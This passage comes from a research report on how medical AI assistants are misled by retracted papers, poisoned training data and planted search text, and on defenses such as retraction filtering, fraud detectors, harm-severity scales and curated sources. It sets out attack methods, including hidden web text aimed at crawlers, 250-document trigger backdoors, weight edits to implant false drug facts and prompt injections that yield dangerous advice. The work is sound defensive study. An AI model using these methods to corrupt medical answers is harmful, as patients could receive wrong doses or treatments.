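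All three models recognised the same 14 articles as retracted. Independent guesses at the same rates would have overlapped on fewer than one, so the correct answers were not just luck. The models had evidently learned something about some of the retractions in training, but for most of these well-known papers they could not link it to the title and abstract.

False alarms were rare in this study. Across 34,070 sound articles, the models wrongly labelled an article as retracted 55 times, or in about 0.1% of usable answers, though nearly half of their answers were unusable. False alarms were more common in a study by Konradin Metze and colleagues, described in Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*. They gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 papers, made up of 50 retracted papers by the anaesthetist Joachim Boldt, 50 of his valid papers, and 32 by other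 researchers named J. Boldt. On average, the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's valid papers and about 4.5% of those by his namesakes. The chatbots may have relied partly on the author's reputation, which would be unfair to his co-authors and would miss fraud by less notorious researchers.

Looking up the record avoids these problems, but only if the system does it. Labenbacher and colleagues tested live products and credited ChatGPT 5 and Claude with broader retrieval than the research tools, but ChatGPT 5 still failed on 7 of 15 articles. Designers therefore shouldn't let the model decide when a paper needs checking.

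### Filtering a corpus step by step

The operator first needs the DOI (the permanent code that publishers assign to an article) or PubMed number of every document. Like a provenance label, this identifier has to stay with every passage when the software splits the document.

Next, the software compares the identifiers with the Retraction Watch database, which Crossref distributes as a file, and with PubMed, which marks retracted articles in its "publication type" field. Matching can go wrong, as Thelwall and colleagues experienced. Some journals give the retraction notice its own DOI, so a search for that DOI won't find the article. Titles are a useful backup, but databases sometimes garble the Greek letters, hyphens and subscripts in them. Not every entry in the Retraction Watch file is a retraction. Some articles have only an expression of concern, and journals have replaced others with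 corrected versions that an assistant should be able to use.

The operator then decides whether to remove a retracted paper or label it. Labenbacher and colleagues recommend that research tools exclude or clearly flag such papers, and that general assistants label them because people may ask about them for historical reasons. Removal is safer for a clinical assistant because a label works only if it changes what the generator writes. In Liang and colleagues' test, low trust ratings cut an attack's success rate by only about half.

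The software should remove passages from retracted papers before the retriever ranks the results. In the earlier brelonaxine example, the passage with the false dose pushed the kidney warning out of the top three. Suppose that passage came from a retracted trial. Removing it before ranking would put the kidney warning back in third place, so the generator would receive it. If the software waited until after ranking, the generator would receive only the other two passages.

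Finally, the operator has to repeat the comparison on a schedule. With a weekly update, a retracted paper can stay in the corpus for up to a week after the databases record the retraction. Checking every reference live, just before the answer appears, would shorten this delay, and Labenbacher and colleagues recommend such checks against Crossref or PubMed. These checks would also catch a retracted paper that came from the model's training data, provided that the answer cites it.

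Even a careful operator will miss some retracted papers. Ivan Oransky, a co-founder of Retraction Watch, told MIT Technology Review that he doesn't describe its database as comprehensive, because keeping it accurate requires manual work. A copy of a paper on a personal website may have no DOI to match against the database. Filtering out a retracted paper also leaves in place every review, meta-analysis and later paper that relied on it, unless the operator traces the citations.

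### Fraud that no journal has retracted

The largest gap is fraud that nobody has yet exposed or retracted. The 2019 bone-cancer article would have passed every retraction filter for about seven years, and the bixonimania preprints for almost two. Limiting the corpus to guidelines and drug labels keeps out most such papers but also excludes much of the newest research. Some developers therefore try to predict which papers journals will retract.

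Asking a general model to find errors doesn't work well for screening a corpus, because it flags too many papers. Thelwall had three models look for clear mistakes in the methods of published articles from eight journals. Gemma 3 flagged 97% to 100% of the articles, depending on the journal, and the lowest rate for any model was 58%. He checked claims about 30 articles by hand and found only two plausible cases.

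Pub-Guard-LLM, built by Chen and colleagues, does better because it was trained on known cases. They collected 12,192 biomedical articles from PubMed, including retracted ones, and fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on 10,000 of them. The model uses the title, the abstract and information about the reputation of the authors, institutions and journal to predict whether an article will be retracted, and it explains each prediction. Its F1 score was 68.6 out of 100 on 500 new articles about various diseases, and between 75.8 and 82.3 on four sets of cancer papers. Over all five sets, it averaged 76.2, while the best competing system averaged 66.9. The cancer scores may be somewhat inflated, because those sets contained more retracted papers than the general one, and a higher share of true cases tends to raise F1.

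The same effect matters much more in practice, because 22.4% of the articles in the general test were retracted, while only an estimated 2% of papers resemble paper-mill products. An F1 score doesn't separate missed cases from false alarms, but if the system flagged as many articles as were truly retracted, it found about 69% of the retracted articles and wrongly flagged about 9% of the sound ones. If 2% of PubMed's 2,700 new articles each day are fraudulent, a detector with those rates would flag 37 of the 54 fraudulent articles and about 240 sound ones, so only about one flag in seven or eight would be right.

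Much of the system's accuracy depends on the reputation of authors, institutions and journals. Without this added information, its average F1 score falls from 76.2 to 66.5. In a bias test, it showed signs of treating articles from low-ranked journals differently from similar articles elsewhere in 46.1% of cases. Having the model compare each article with related ones from PubMed reduced bias the most, but lowered the F1 score to 49.9. This is a serious weakness in a fraud detector, because it could miss a fabricated trial in a prestigious journal and flag honest work from a little-known clinic.

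The training labels are also flawed, because the articles marked as not retracted almost certainly include undiscovered fraud. The system may therefore have learned to recognise the kinds of fraud that journals already catch. Chen and colleagues advise against using its predictions to reject manuscripts automatically or to accuse anyone of misconduct. An operator could still use the scores to decide which papers a specialist should read first, starting with those that an assistant cites most often in answers about treatment.

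## False medical text in training data compared with false text in the search collection

Deleting a false paper from the search collection does not always remove its claims from the answers, because the generator may have learned them in training. An attacker can try to teach the generator false claims by putting them into its training data, which is called training-time poisoning. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, found that replacing 0.001% of a model's training text with medical misinformation made it more likely to write harmful statements. The effect was much smaller than that of a false document in the prompt. However, readers get no citation that might expose a falsehood learned in training.

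### Training text that outsiders can write

Alber and colleagues worked with The Pile, a public collection of 22 datasets for training language models. In the supplement to their paper, they assess whether an outsider could slip misinformation into each dataset if someone compiled it again today. They rate seven as vulnerable: two collections of web pages (Common Crawl and OpenWebText), GitHub, Stack Exchange, Hacker News, and two sets of subtitles. They rate the other 15 as stable, including PubMed abstracts, full papers from PubMed Central, and Wikipedia.

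Most medical terms in The Pile come from the two PubMed datasets. But *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 27.4% of the medical concepts in The Pile come from unmoderated web sources. The true exposure is probably higher, because some sources rated "stable" can also contain false text. Paper mills get fraudulent articles into PubMed, and anyone can edit Wikipedia shortly before a developer copies it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that well-timed edits could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. That would be about 0.27% of one widely used training collection, or 270 times the lowest rate that Alber and colleagues found harmful.

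An attacker could also put false articles on ordinary websites. NYU Langone, the medical centre where the study's senior author works, describes hiding them in a page's code, where visitors can't see them but a program that collects web pages can. Alber and colleagues simulated the attack and did not try to get false text into anyone else's training data. NYU Langone says they injected misinformation into models such as GPT-4 and LLaMA 2, but the study's supplement shows that they trained their own models.

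### How the false articles replaced genuine text

GPT-3.5 wrote the false articles, despite safeguards meant to prevent this. The articles read like research papers but contradicted accepted practice on selected topics in general medicine, neurosurgery and medication. The researchers paid less than $100 for 50,000 articles averaging 600 tokens.

The researchers left The Pile unchanged and modified the training program so that it sometimes drew a false article instead of genuine text. Each training step covered about 1.05 million tokens. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, an average of 5,242 of these came from false articles. The researchers trained one clean and six poisoned 1.3-billion-parameter models on 31.4 billion tokens each. They also trained 4-billion-parameter models on 104.7 billion tokens each. The last two columns of the table were calculated from these figures.

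| Model size | False share of tokens | False tokens | Equivalent in 600-token articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 1% | 314 million | 523,000 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.5% | 157 million | 262,000 |
| 4 billion | 0.1% | 105 million | 175,000 |
| 4 billion | 0.001% | 1.05 million | 1,750 |

At 0.5% and 1%, the training must have repeated the same articles several times. At 0.001%, about 1,750 articles would have been enough, at a cost of less than $4.

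### The harm review

The researchers tested the models by giving them the beginning of a sentence to continue. For brelonaxine, the invented hives drug, such prompts would be "brelonaxine treatment" or "brelonaxine risks". Clinicians then judged hundreds of passages for potential harm without knowing which model had written them.

The lowest rate at which harm increased significantly was 0.001%, in a 4-billion-parameter model. Artsi and colleagues give this increase as 4.8% without saying whether it is in percentage points or relative, though percentage points are much more likely. If 30% of the clean model's passages were harmful, for example, a relative increase of 4.8% would raise that only to 31.4%, and the reviewers would have needed more than 5,000 passages from each model to distinguish the difference from chance.

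Artsi and colleagues describe the prompts as adversarial, but most of those listed in the supplement are neutral. A few prompts about vaccines, such as those ending in "dangers", invite a negative answer. The comparison with a clean model accounts for the effect of these prompts and for the errors that a small model makes without poisoning.

### Why medical benchmarks missed the damage

The poisoned models did as well as the clean ones on standard tests. These included two tests of general language ability and five sets of medical questions, with 6,493 questions in total. A developer who relied on these scores would have had no reason to suspect the poisoned models.

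One likely reason is that the false articles covered few topics, so few test questions touched on them. Models also choose among fixed answers on the medical tests, while the reviewers read what the models wrote freely. Models this small may also score little better than guessing on medical examinations, which would leave their scores little room to fall. The result therefore shows that a good benchmark score can't rule out harm from false training text, but a larger model's scores might have dropped somewhat.

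The harm review detected the poisoning because the researchers knew which topics to ask about. A developer without that knowledge would have to test thousands of topics or screen the model's answers. Alber and colleagues propose screening answers by comparing them with a medical knowledge graph.

### Changing a model's weights directly

A few months earlier, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, implanted false facts without any training data. (This is a different group from the one that tested the order of conflicting web pages.) They changed about 1.1% of a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. These weights are in a layer that works somewhat like a lookup table, linking a subject such as "the starting dose of brelonaxine" to the information the model has stored about it. A small, calculated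 change to the weights links the subject to a false value instead.

On 1,025 biomedical facts, the false completion became much more likely and the true one less likely, even when the researchers reworded the prompt. Performance on unrelated text stayed the same. In a separate test, an altered Llama 3 model answered 36.0% of medical examination questions differently from the original, though a different answer is not always wrong.

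This attack requires access to the weights, which an outsider doesn't have for a commercial chatbot. But anyone can download an open model, alter it and upload it again under a plausible name. A hospital that builds its assistant on an open model therefore has to check where its copy came from.

### How many training documents an attack needs

Alber and colleagues set the amount of false text as a share of the training data. If an attack's success depends on that share, attacks become harder as training sets grow. In a set of 10 trillion tokens, 0.001% would be 100 million tokens, or about 167,000 articles of roughly 600 tokens each. If success depends on the number of documents instead, roughly 1,750 might still be enough.

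Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested this in October 2025. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving larger models proportionally more training text. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents that taught the model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a trigger phrase. In this case, the behaviour was writing gibberish.

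The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents and failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If success had depended on this share, the attack on the largest model would have required more than 5,000 documents.

The researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples, even as the number of clean ones rose from 1,000 to 100,000. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* compared 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that larger ones learned harmful behaviour more readily from poisoned data. Neither result suggests that large models are safe because they are trained on so much genuine text.

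It is less clear that the finding applies to false medical facts. A trigger phrase, like the word "bixonimania", appears almost nowhere else, so the model learns nothing different from genuine text. But every true statement of a drug's dose contradicts a false one. If the training data mention brelonaxine's dose 40 times, 250 false documents might well outweigh those mentions, but they would probably have little effect against hundreds of thousands of true statements about a common painkiller. The number of false documents an attacker needs would then depend on how much has been written about the topic. Alber and colleagues' counts suggest that specific drugs would be among the easiest topics to attack, since their names were among the rarest medical terms the team looked for in The Pile. Terms related to depression, stroke and blood pressure were the most common.

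The poisoned behaviour also has to survive the rest of training. Souly and colleagues taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and the backdoor slowly weakened when they continued training on clean text. They did not test whether their backdoors survive post-training, and they call earlier findings on this inconclusive. According to Anthropic's summary, the attacker's main obstacle is getting a developer to include the poisoned documents in the training data, rather than the number of documents needed.

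### The two routes side by side

| | False text in training data | False text in the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Ability to publish text that a developer collects and keeps | Ability to add a document to the collection that the assistant searches |
| Number of texts | About 1,750 articles for a small rise in harm; 250 documents for a trigger backdoor | Often one to five per targeted question |
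| Delay before effect | Usually months, until the developer trains and releases a new model | Until the system next updates its corpus, or almost none with live web search |
| Reach across questions | Potentially any question on the topic, in every product built on the model | Questions that retrieve the passage, in every system that searches the collection |
| Visibility to the reader | None, since the answer has no source for the false claim | The assistant may cite the false document |
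| Ease of removal | Difficult; requires retraining or further training | Simple once someone finds the passage and its copies |

The search collection is the better target for most attackers because attacking it requires fewer false texts, and they can check the result by asking the assistant a question. Microsoft Copilot described bixonimania about four weeks after the first blog post, whereas someone who poisons training data may wait a year without learning whether a developer used the text.

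Planting false text in training data suits an attacker who wants to influence a whole topic, such as vaccine safety, and can't predict individual questions. The falsehood could then affect even assistants that search only trustworthy sources, because their generator was trained on it.

An attacker can use a single page on the open web to plant false medical text in both the search collection and the training data. A chatbot with web search may retrieve the page within days, and a developer may collect it for training later. Deleting the page ends the retrieval risk, but the text may still enter training data if a web archive has already copied it.

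### Whether good retrieval repairs a poisoned model

Alber and colleagues tested retrieval on the 4-billion-parameter model with 0.001% false training text. They embedded 23,474,386 PubMed abstracts with MedCPT, compared all of them with each of 30 prompts, and put the closest abstract in front of the prompt. This did not significantly reduce the rate of harmful answers. Adding an instruction to follow evidence-based medicine did not significantly reduce it either. They also fine-tuned a model with 0.1% false training text on 16,407 medical questions and answers, again without a significant reduction.

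This is weak evidence that retrieval can't help. As Alber and colleagues point out, their model had not learned to follow instructions or make good use of retrieved text, and just continued whatever came before. The searches also returned only nine different abstracts, and an abstract about a vaccine doesn't necessarily address the false claim about it.

Poisoning had also raised the share of harmful passages by only about 4.8 percentage points, which was the most that retrieval could have undone. If about 30% of passages were harmful, the reviewers would have needed roughly 500 passages with retrieval and 500 without it for a drop of that size to be statistically significant. A smaller drop would have required many more.

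In tests on finished assistants, correct web pages from the HealthContradict collection made six open models more accurate on average. A poisoned assistant might also benefit if the search finds a passage about the exact point in question. When the search fails, as it often did in Kim and colleagues' tests, the model relies on what it learned in training, including any false claims.

### Whether a clean model resists false retrieved text

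Clean training data don't protect a model from false text in the search collection. As far as anyone knows, nobody had planted medical falsehoods in the training data of GPT-4.1 or GPT-5, yet a single false document was enough to mislead both on almost all general health questions.

When a search returns both a true document and a false one, a clean model's medical knowledge probably helps it choose between them. Training-time poisoning could remove that advantage. Suppose a model has learned from false articles that brelonaxine's dose is 50 mg, and the search returns one passage with that dose and one with the correct dose of 5 mg. A clean model might choose the correct passage, but the poisoned model's training favors the false one. Small amounts of poison in both the training data and the search collection could therefore do more damage than the separate results suggest, but none of the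 studies described here tested the combination.

### Why the published rates are not comparable

GPT-4.1's accuracy on yes-or-no questions about treatments fell by more than 84 percentage points with one false document, while 0.001% false training text raised the rate of harmful passages of any kind by about 4.8 points. These figures measure different things, so they don't show that a poisoned search collection is 17 times as dangerous as poisoned training data. The first can include wrong answers that are harmless, and the second can include harmful passages that don't repeat the planted claim.

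Alber and colleagues tested small models that only continue text, whereas GPT-4.1 is a large commercial assistant trained to use the documents it receives. A given percentage of poisoned text also means different things in training and retrieval. A false passage that makes up a millionth of a corpus can fill a third of the prompt if the system fetches three passages, but no single document has a comparable influence during training.

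Both figures also leave out the chance that false text reaches the prompt or the training data. Xian and colleagues measured part of this chance for retrieval, but no similar figure exists for medical training data because developers rarely disclose which web pages they keep.

A fair comparison would use one model and one set of false articles about an invented drug. Researchers could add the articles to the training data of one copy and to the search collection of another, then ask both the same questions and have the same clinicians judge the answers. Testing a third copy with the articles in both places would show whether the two kinds of poisoning reinforce each other.

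## Rating how much harm a false answer could do

The answer change rate gives every false answer the same weight. If one attack makes an assistant give the wrong approval year for brelonaxine, the invented hives drug, and another makes it give ten times the right dose, both can score 20%. The 46.1% acceptance rate for fabricated recommendations in discharge notes has the same limitation. The answer change rate also misses some dangerous answers. If a planted passage pushes the kidney warning out of the prompt but the assistant still gives the right dose, the answer counts as unaffected.

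To measure danger, researchers also have to rate the severity of possible harm. Existing hospital scales describe what happened to a patient, but a researcher testing an assistant has only its answer.

### Scales for errors in patient care

The US National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention, or NCC MERP (2022), publishes an index that sorts medication errors into nine categories by outcome.

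| Category | What happened |
|---|---|
| A | Circumstances could have caused an error |
| B | An error occurred but did not reach the patient |
| C | The error reached the patient but did no harm |
| D | The patient needed monitoring to confirm that there was no harm, or treatment to prevent it |
| E | The error may have contributed to temporary harm that required treatment |
| F | The error may have contributed to temporary harm that led to or prolonged a hospital stay |
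| G | The error may have contributed to permanent harm |
| H | The patient needed treatment to stay alive, such as resuscitation |
| I | The error may have contributed to the patient's death |

The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) separates incidents, which reach the patient, from near misses, which don't, and unsafe conditions, which make an incident more likely. Its harm scale has five levels: no harm, mild harm, moderate harm, severe harm and death. The Oregon Patient Safety Commission's reporting form, *What was the extent of harm to the patient?*, uses similar wording. It defines severe harm as bodily injury that "interferes significantly with functional ability or quality of life", and moderate harm as affecting either one less seriously. The person filling in the form estimates how impaired the patient is likely to be after treatment.

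The table applies both scales to false answers about brelonaxine.

| Error and outcome | NCC MERP index | AHRQ scale |
|---|---|---|
| Dose: a doctor prescribes 50 mg instead of 5 mg, and the pharmacist stops it | B | Near miss |
| Dose: the patient takes 50 mg, needs resuscitation and recovers fully | H | Probably mild |
| Missed contraindication: a patient with liver disease takes the drug and permanently loses some liver function | G | Moderate or severe |
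| Wrong diagnosis: the doctor mistakes lung damage from the drug for an infection and continues the drug, and the patient recovers after a week in hospital | F, for the failure to stop the drug | Probably mild |

The scales rank the second and third patients in opposite orders because the index gives more weight to the emergency and the AHRQ scale to the lasting damage. The wrong diagnosis fits the index poorly, since it is not a medication error. AHRQ has a separate format for reporting whether clinicians missed an opportunity to reach the right diagnosis with the information available at the time. If that information included a planted report, they may not have missed such an opportunity.

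The same false dose can fall anywhere from category B to I, depending on who notices it and how the patient reacts. A planted passage that nobody has retrieved belongs in category A, and so, strictly speaking, does every false answer in a laboratory study. Researchers therefore have to rate the harm an answer could do if someone followed it.

Raters often disagree even when they know the outcome. *The reliability of AHRQ Common Format Harm Scales* (2015) describes two surveys in which hospital safety managers rated nine written scenarios, each survey using a different version of the scale. For three scenarios, fewer than 60% of the managers chose the same level. Agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa) was 0.51 for the older version and 0.47 for the newer one. Experienced raters reached 0.58 with the newer version. Managers using that version had trouble telling moderate harm from mild or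 severe harm. Raters who have to imagine the outcome could easily disagree more.

### Studies that rate AI advice

The most detailed ratings come from Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*. They adapted 100 cases in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist for written advice, and listed 4,249 actions that a doctor might take in response. Three physicians, including at least two specialists, rated each action from 1 to 9. A score of 7 or more means the doctor should take the action, so leaving it out is an error of omission. A score of 3 or less means the doctor should avoid it, so recommending it is an error of commission. Errors are severe for actions scored 1 or 9, moderate for 2 or 8, and mild for 3 or 7.

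Wu and colleagues report 95.5% agreement on the appropriate and inappropriate actions, but they counted scores within two points of each other as agreement. Three physicians who scored an omission as mild, moderate and severe would count as agreeing. Most ratings were closer, with 84% identical or nearly so. The researchers counted an error as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe.

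In the latest version of the study, with tests run up to June 2026, 20 language models and four clinical assistants with retrieval answered the cases. Depending on the system, the advice could have led to severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, compared with 37% if the doctor did nothing. The four assistants had the lowest error rates. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, though the strict grading often counted implied actions as missing.

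Nobody planted false text in this test, so it shows how these systems perform without an attack. The large share of omissions suggests that attack studies should also count the warnings and medical tests that answers leave out.

In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (*JAMA Network Open*, December 2025), five clinicians sorted 12 attack scenarios into three harm levels. They decided by discussion, so the study can't show how well independent raters would have agreed. Moderate harm included recommending ginseng for diabetes, which could delay proper treatment. Extremely high harm included recommending thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, for nausea in pregnancy. The researchers ran each attack three times on each of three small commercial models and counted how often the model made the unsafe recommendation.

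| Harm level | Scenarios | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 3 | 27 of 27 |
| High | 4 | 33 of 36 |
| Extremely high | 5 | 42 of 45 |

The paper reports the last two results the other way round, but only the order shown here is consistent with nine runs per scenario and with the paper's results for individual scenarios. The difference is small either way, and the attacks nearly always worked at every level.

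This does not prove that models ignore severity. Every extremely harmful scenario used fabricated evidence, such as an invented guideline, while the others used instructions tailored to the patient. The more dangerous recommendations may have succeeded only because of that difference. Claude 3 Haiku refused to recommend thalidomide in all three runs. A refined attack with the same scenario on larger models succeeded in all five runs with each of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in four of five with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

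Severity may matter more when the user asks a follow-up question. After a question about safety, the unsafe recommendation persisted to the end of 91% of the ginseng conversations, compared with 50% to 61% of those about opioids, pregnancy and a dangerous drug interaction. A patient who asks whether a drug is safe may sometimes get a better answer, but 50% is still a high rate for such drugs. All these attacks inserted hidden text into the user's messages, so the rates don't apply directly to false facts in a corpus.

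A coarser scale makes results harder to interpret. For an audit in BMJ Open, researchers asked Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok 50 questions each in February 2025, and two experts per subject rated the answers. They rated 30% somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*. An answer was problematic if it could plausibly lead a layperson to an ineffective treatment or to harm, according to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*. Recommending a useless supplement and recommending a dangerous one would therefore both count as problematic.

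The researchers planted no text, but they designed the questions to push the chatbots toward misinformation. Of the 49 highly problematic answers, 40 came from open-ended questions. The chatbots have changed since the audit, but it still shows why an attack study needs a comparison without the attack.

Many inaccurate answers are harmless. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* covers 44 chatbot answers about a wrist injury. Eight contained an inaccurate or misleading statement, but none met the criterion for potentially harmful advice. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* cites a larger study by Draelos and colleagues, in which 21.6% to 43.2% of each chatbot's answers to patients' questions were problematic and 5% to 13% were unsafe.

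### Language models as judges

Physicians can't review every answer from every new model, so researchers increasingly use language models to help. Wu and colleagues had their models match each piece of advice to a list of actions that physicians had already rated for severity, so the models did not rate severity themselves. Across 1,410 such judgments, the models' matches agreed with the physicians' (kappa 0.804) about as well as the physicians' matches agreed with one another (0.784).

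In *No-Harm-Jury* (Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa, 2026), five language models rated 2,849 answers to medical test questions on seven kinds of harm, including false information, loss of privacy and unnecessary cost. They scored each kind from 0 to 1, and an answer counted as critical if the median score for any kind reached 0.4. Between 2.9% and 13.4% of answers were critical, depending on the question set.

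The judges differed widely. Gemma 3's scores for social harm were about twice the jury's average, while Qwen2.5-Coder's scores for false information were 0.4 times the average. The median limits the influence of one unusual judge but can't correct an error that most judges share.

One of the judges, Ministral-14B, had also written all the answers, and its score was among those that most often became the median. A model that has learned a false dose may write it in an answer and then rate that answer as harmless. The other four judges offer some protection if they have learned the right dose, but for a new drug perhaps none of them will have. Letting the judges read the retrieved passages could make matters worse, because a planted passage would appear to support the false answer.

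Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa also left out 151 empty answers. These contain no false statements, but Wu and colleagues' results for doing nothing show that a lack of advice can also be dangerous.

Human reviewers who know the right dose can avoid these errors. Researchers can also hide which system wrote an answer, as Alber and colleagues did in their harm review, so that reviewers don't judge an attacked system more harshly.

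### Two attacks with the same answer change rate

Suppose two attacks each change 20 of 100 answers about brelonaxine. Attack A raises the starting dose from 5 mg to 50 mg. Attack B falsely advises patients to take the drug with food, which makes it less effective, so their hives last longer. A simple estimate of the expected harm is

H = N × a × (1 − c) × w

where N is the number of patients whose care depends on one of these answers, a is the answer change rate, c is the chance that a pharmacist or clinician notices the error in time, and w is the weight given to the harm. The estimate assumes that every patient who follows the false answer suffers that harm. All the numbers below are invented.

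| | Attack A: tenfold dose | Attack B: take with food |
|---|---|---|
| Patients whose care depends on an answer | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Patients with a false answer (20%) | 200 | 400 |
| Chance that someone notices | 95% | 50% |
| Patients who follow the false answer | 10 | 200 |
| Severity | Severe | Mild |

Attack B reaches 20 times as many patients, so the ranking depends on whether one severe harm counts for more than 20 mild ones.

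| Weights, mild to severe | Harm from A | Harm from B | Worse attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 30 | 200 | B |
| 1 to 24 | 240 | 200 | A |
| 1 to 100 | 1,000 | 200 | A |

Wu and colleagues use the middle weights, with 8 for moderate harm. They chose these weights because small changes to them barely altered the ranking of models. That stability doesn't establish that a severe injury is as bad as 24 mild ones. The ranking of the two attacks also depends on the other assumptions. With the same weights, if pharmacists noticed 96% of the false doses instead of 95%, only eight patients would take the overdose. Attack A's score would then fall to 192, making Attack B the worse of the two.

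None of the studies described here measured how often a pharmacist or clinician catches a planted falsehood. In Wu and colleagues' randomised study of 101 physicians, those who used GPT-5.4 often left out its good recommendations. This shows that doctors don't adopt everything an assistant suggests, but it gives little evidence about whether they would reject a bad recommendation.

Attack studies could report how many changed answers fall into each severity level and let readers decide how to weight the levels. A hospital might then decide that it can't accept any severe errors, however few patients they would affect. It could also use its own records to estimate how many patients would be exposed and how often its pharmacists correct a wrong dose.

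### Whether a planted passage has injured anyone

No study or news report described here documents a patient injury traced to a planted passage. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm from AI, includes Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI chatbot vulnerability produces unsafe medical recommendations, Korean research team finds* (2026), but that article is about the *JAMA Network Open* study, which used simulated conversations and no patients.

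The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that no injury has occurred. To trace an injury to a false answer, an investigator would need the question, the answer, the passages the generator received, and evidence that someone acted on the answer. If the hospital had kept only the prescription, the injury would look like an ordinary dosing error.

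## Limiting the search to guidelines, drug labels and formularies

The simplest defense against planted passages is to search only curated sources, such as guidelines, drug labels and formularies (lists of the medicines a hospital or health service approves, often with advice on their use). Some commercial products already advertise this restriction. It works by keeping false text out of the corpus. An assistant restricted this way would never have found the bixonimania preprints or the text of a retracted trial. If a false passage gets in anyway, the available tests suggest that retrievers still fetch it and that generators often answer as if it were true.

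### Fewer writers and more accountable ones

An attacker needs only a web page to put a false dose of brelonaxine, the invented hives drug, on the open web. To change the official label, the attacker would have to deceive both the manufacturer and the drug regulator, which normally approves such changes. Guidelines and reference works don't need a regulator's approval, but they have named authors or a responsible panel.

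Corrections also work better in curated sources than in journals. A publisher that finds an error in a reference work replaces the entry, while a retracted paper usually stays online. If each entry has a version number, a hospital can later find out which text the assistant had when it gave a wrong answer.

A smaller collection is also easier to check for falsehoods. Nobody could check the 23.9 million PubMed abstracts in MedRAG by hand. LiverTox, the US National Institutes of Health's reference work on liver damage from drugs, has about 1,340 monographs, each on one drug. A pharmacist who spent ten minutes on each would finish in about six working weeks.

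### An assistant that searches only LiverTox

In *Development of retrieval-augmented generation–based large language model for drug-induced liver injury*, Rao, Cholankeril and colleagues (2026) describe an assistant they built on this collection. They divided 1,343 monographs into 8,759 segments of about 1,500 characters and tagged each with its drug and section. If the assistant recognises a drug name in a question, it searches only that drug's monograph. It ranks the segments by similarity to the question, gives extra weight to certain sections, and passes the top five segments to the generator, which cites the sections in its answer.

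Three liver specialists wrote 25 questions and rated the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had produced them.

| Model | LiverTox text in the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 4.58 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Yes | 4.40 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Yes | 4.30 |
| Mistral-7B | Yes | 3.78 |
| GPT-4o | No | 3.64 |
| GPT-4o, told to refer only to LiverTox | No | 3.24 |

Telling GPT-4o to rely on LiverTox without supplying the text did not help. The model often began with "According to the LiverTox database" and then gave wrong information. Naming a curated source is therefore not proof that the model consulted it.

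The specialists found no invented statements in the 100 answers based on LiverTox text. But they also used LiverTox as the answer key, so they would have marked a true finding from a newer paper as invented and a false sentence planted in LiverTox as correct. The questions covered only well-documented drugs under their generic names, and all the models date from 2024 or earlier.

Searching a single monograph blocks some attacks and makes others easier. A planted passage filed under another drug can't affect an answer about brelonaxine, however closely it copies the question. But a monograph has only six or seven segments on average, and the system selects five of them. A false segment tagged as brelonaxine would very probably be among the five, so the tags need as much protection as the text. Rao and colleagues did not test the system with planted text.

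### How current products choose their sources

UpToDate is a reference work for clinicians, and its assistant, UpToDate Expert AI, comes closest to strictly restricting its sources. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Fast, trusted clinical AI answers*, the assistant draws only on UpToDate content, the work of more than 7,600 clinical experts, and links each answer to its sources. Dosing information comes from UpToDate and its drug reference, Lexidrug. HIT Consultant (2025) reports that the Lexidrug material covers about 3,000 drug topics and that 30% of clinicians' questions to UpToDate concern drugs.

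OpenEvidence searches much more widely. Its *Why Was This Source Cited?* describes choosing from millions of research papers, guidelines, regulatory documents and reference materials. UBC Wiki's *Open Evidence* reports that the tool covers over 35 million PubMed publications. The company also has licensing agreements with publishers such as the *New England Journal of Medicine*. This corpus is selective, but most of its entries have no accountable body maintaining them.

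OpenEvidence marks some references as "Highly Relevant", "Top Journal" or "New Research". None of these labels shows that a finding is correct. The company's example of a top journal is *The Lancet*, which published Andrew Wakefield's paper before retracting it. A fabricated trial that appeared last month could be labelled "New Research" as easily as a genuine one.

Medscape says its assistant uses only vetted medical sources, which it says include its own news coverage and breaking news. The assistant could therefore draw on a news report about a false study before anyone has examined the study.

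Experts may review a tool's sources without reviewing its answers. A library guide from Quinnipiac University says that UpToDate's articles go through an editorial process, while OpenEvidence's answers receive no peer or expert review. Presumably, experts don't review each answer that UpToDate's assistant writes either.

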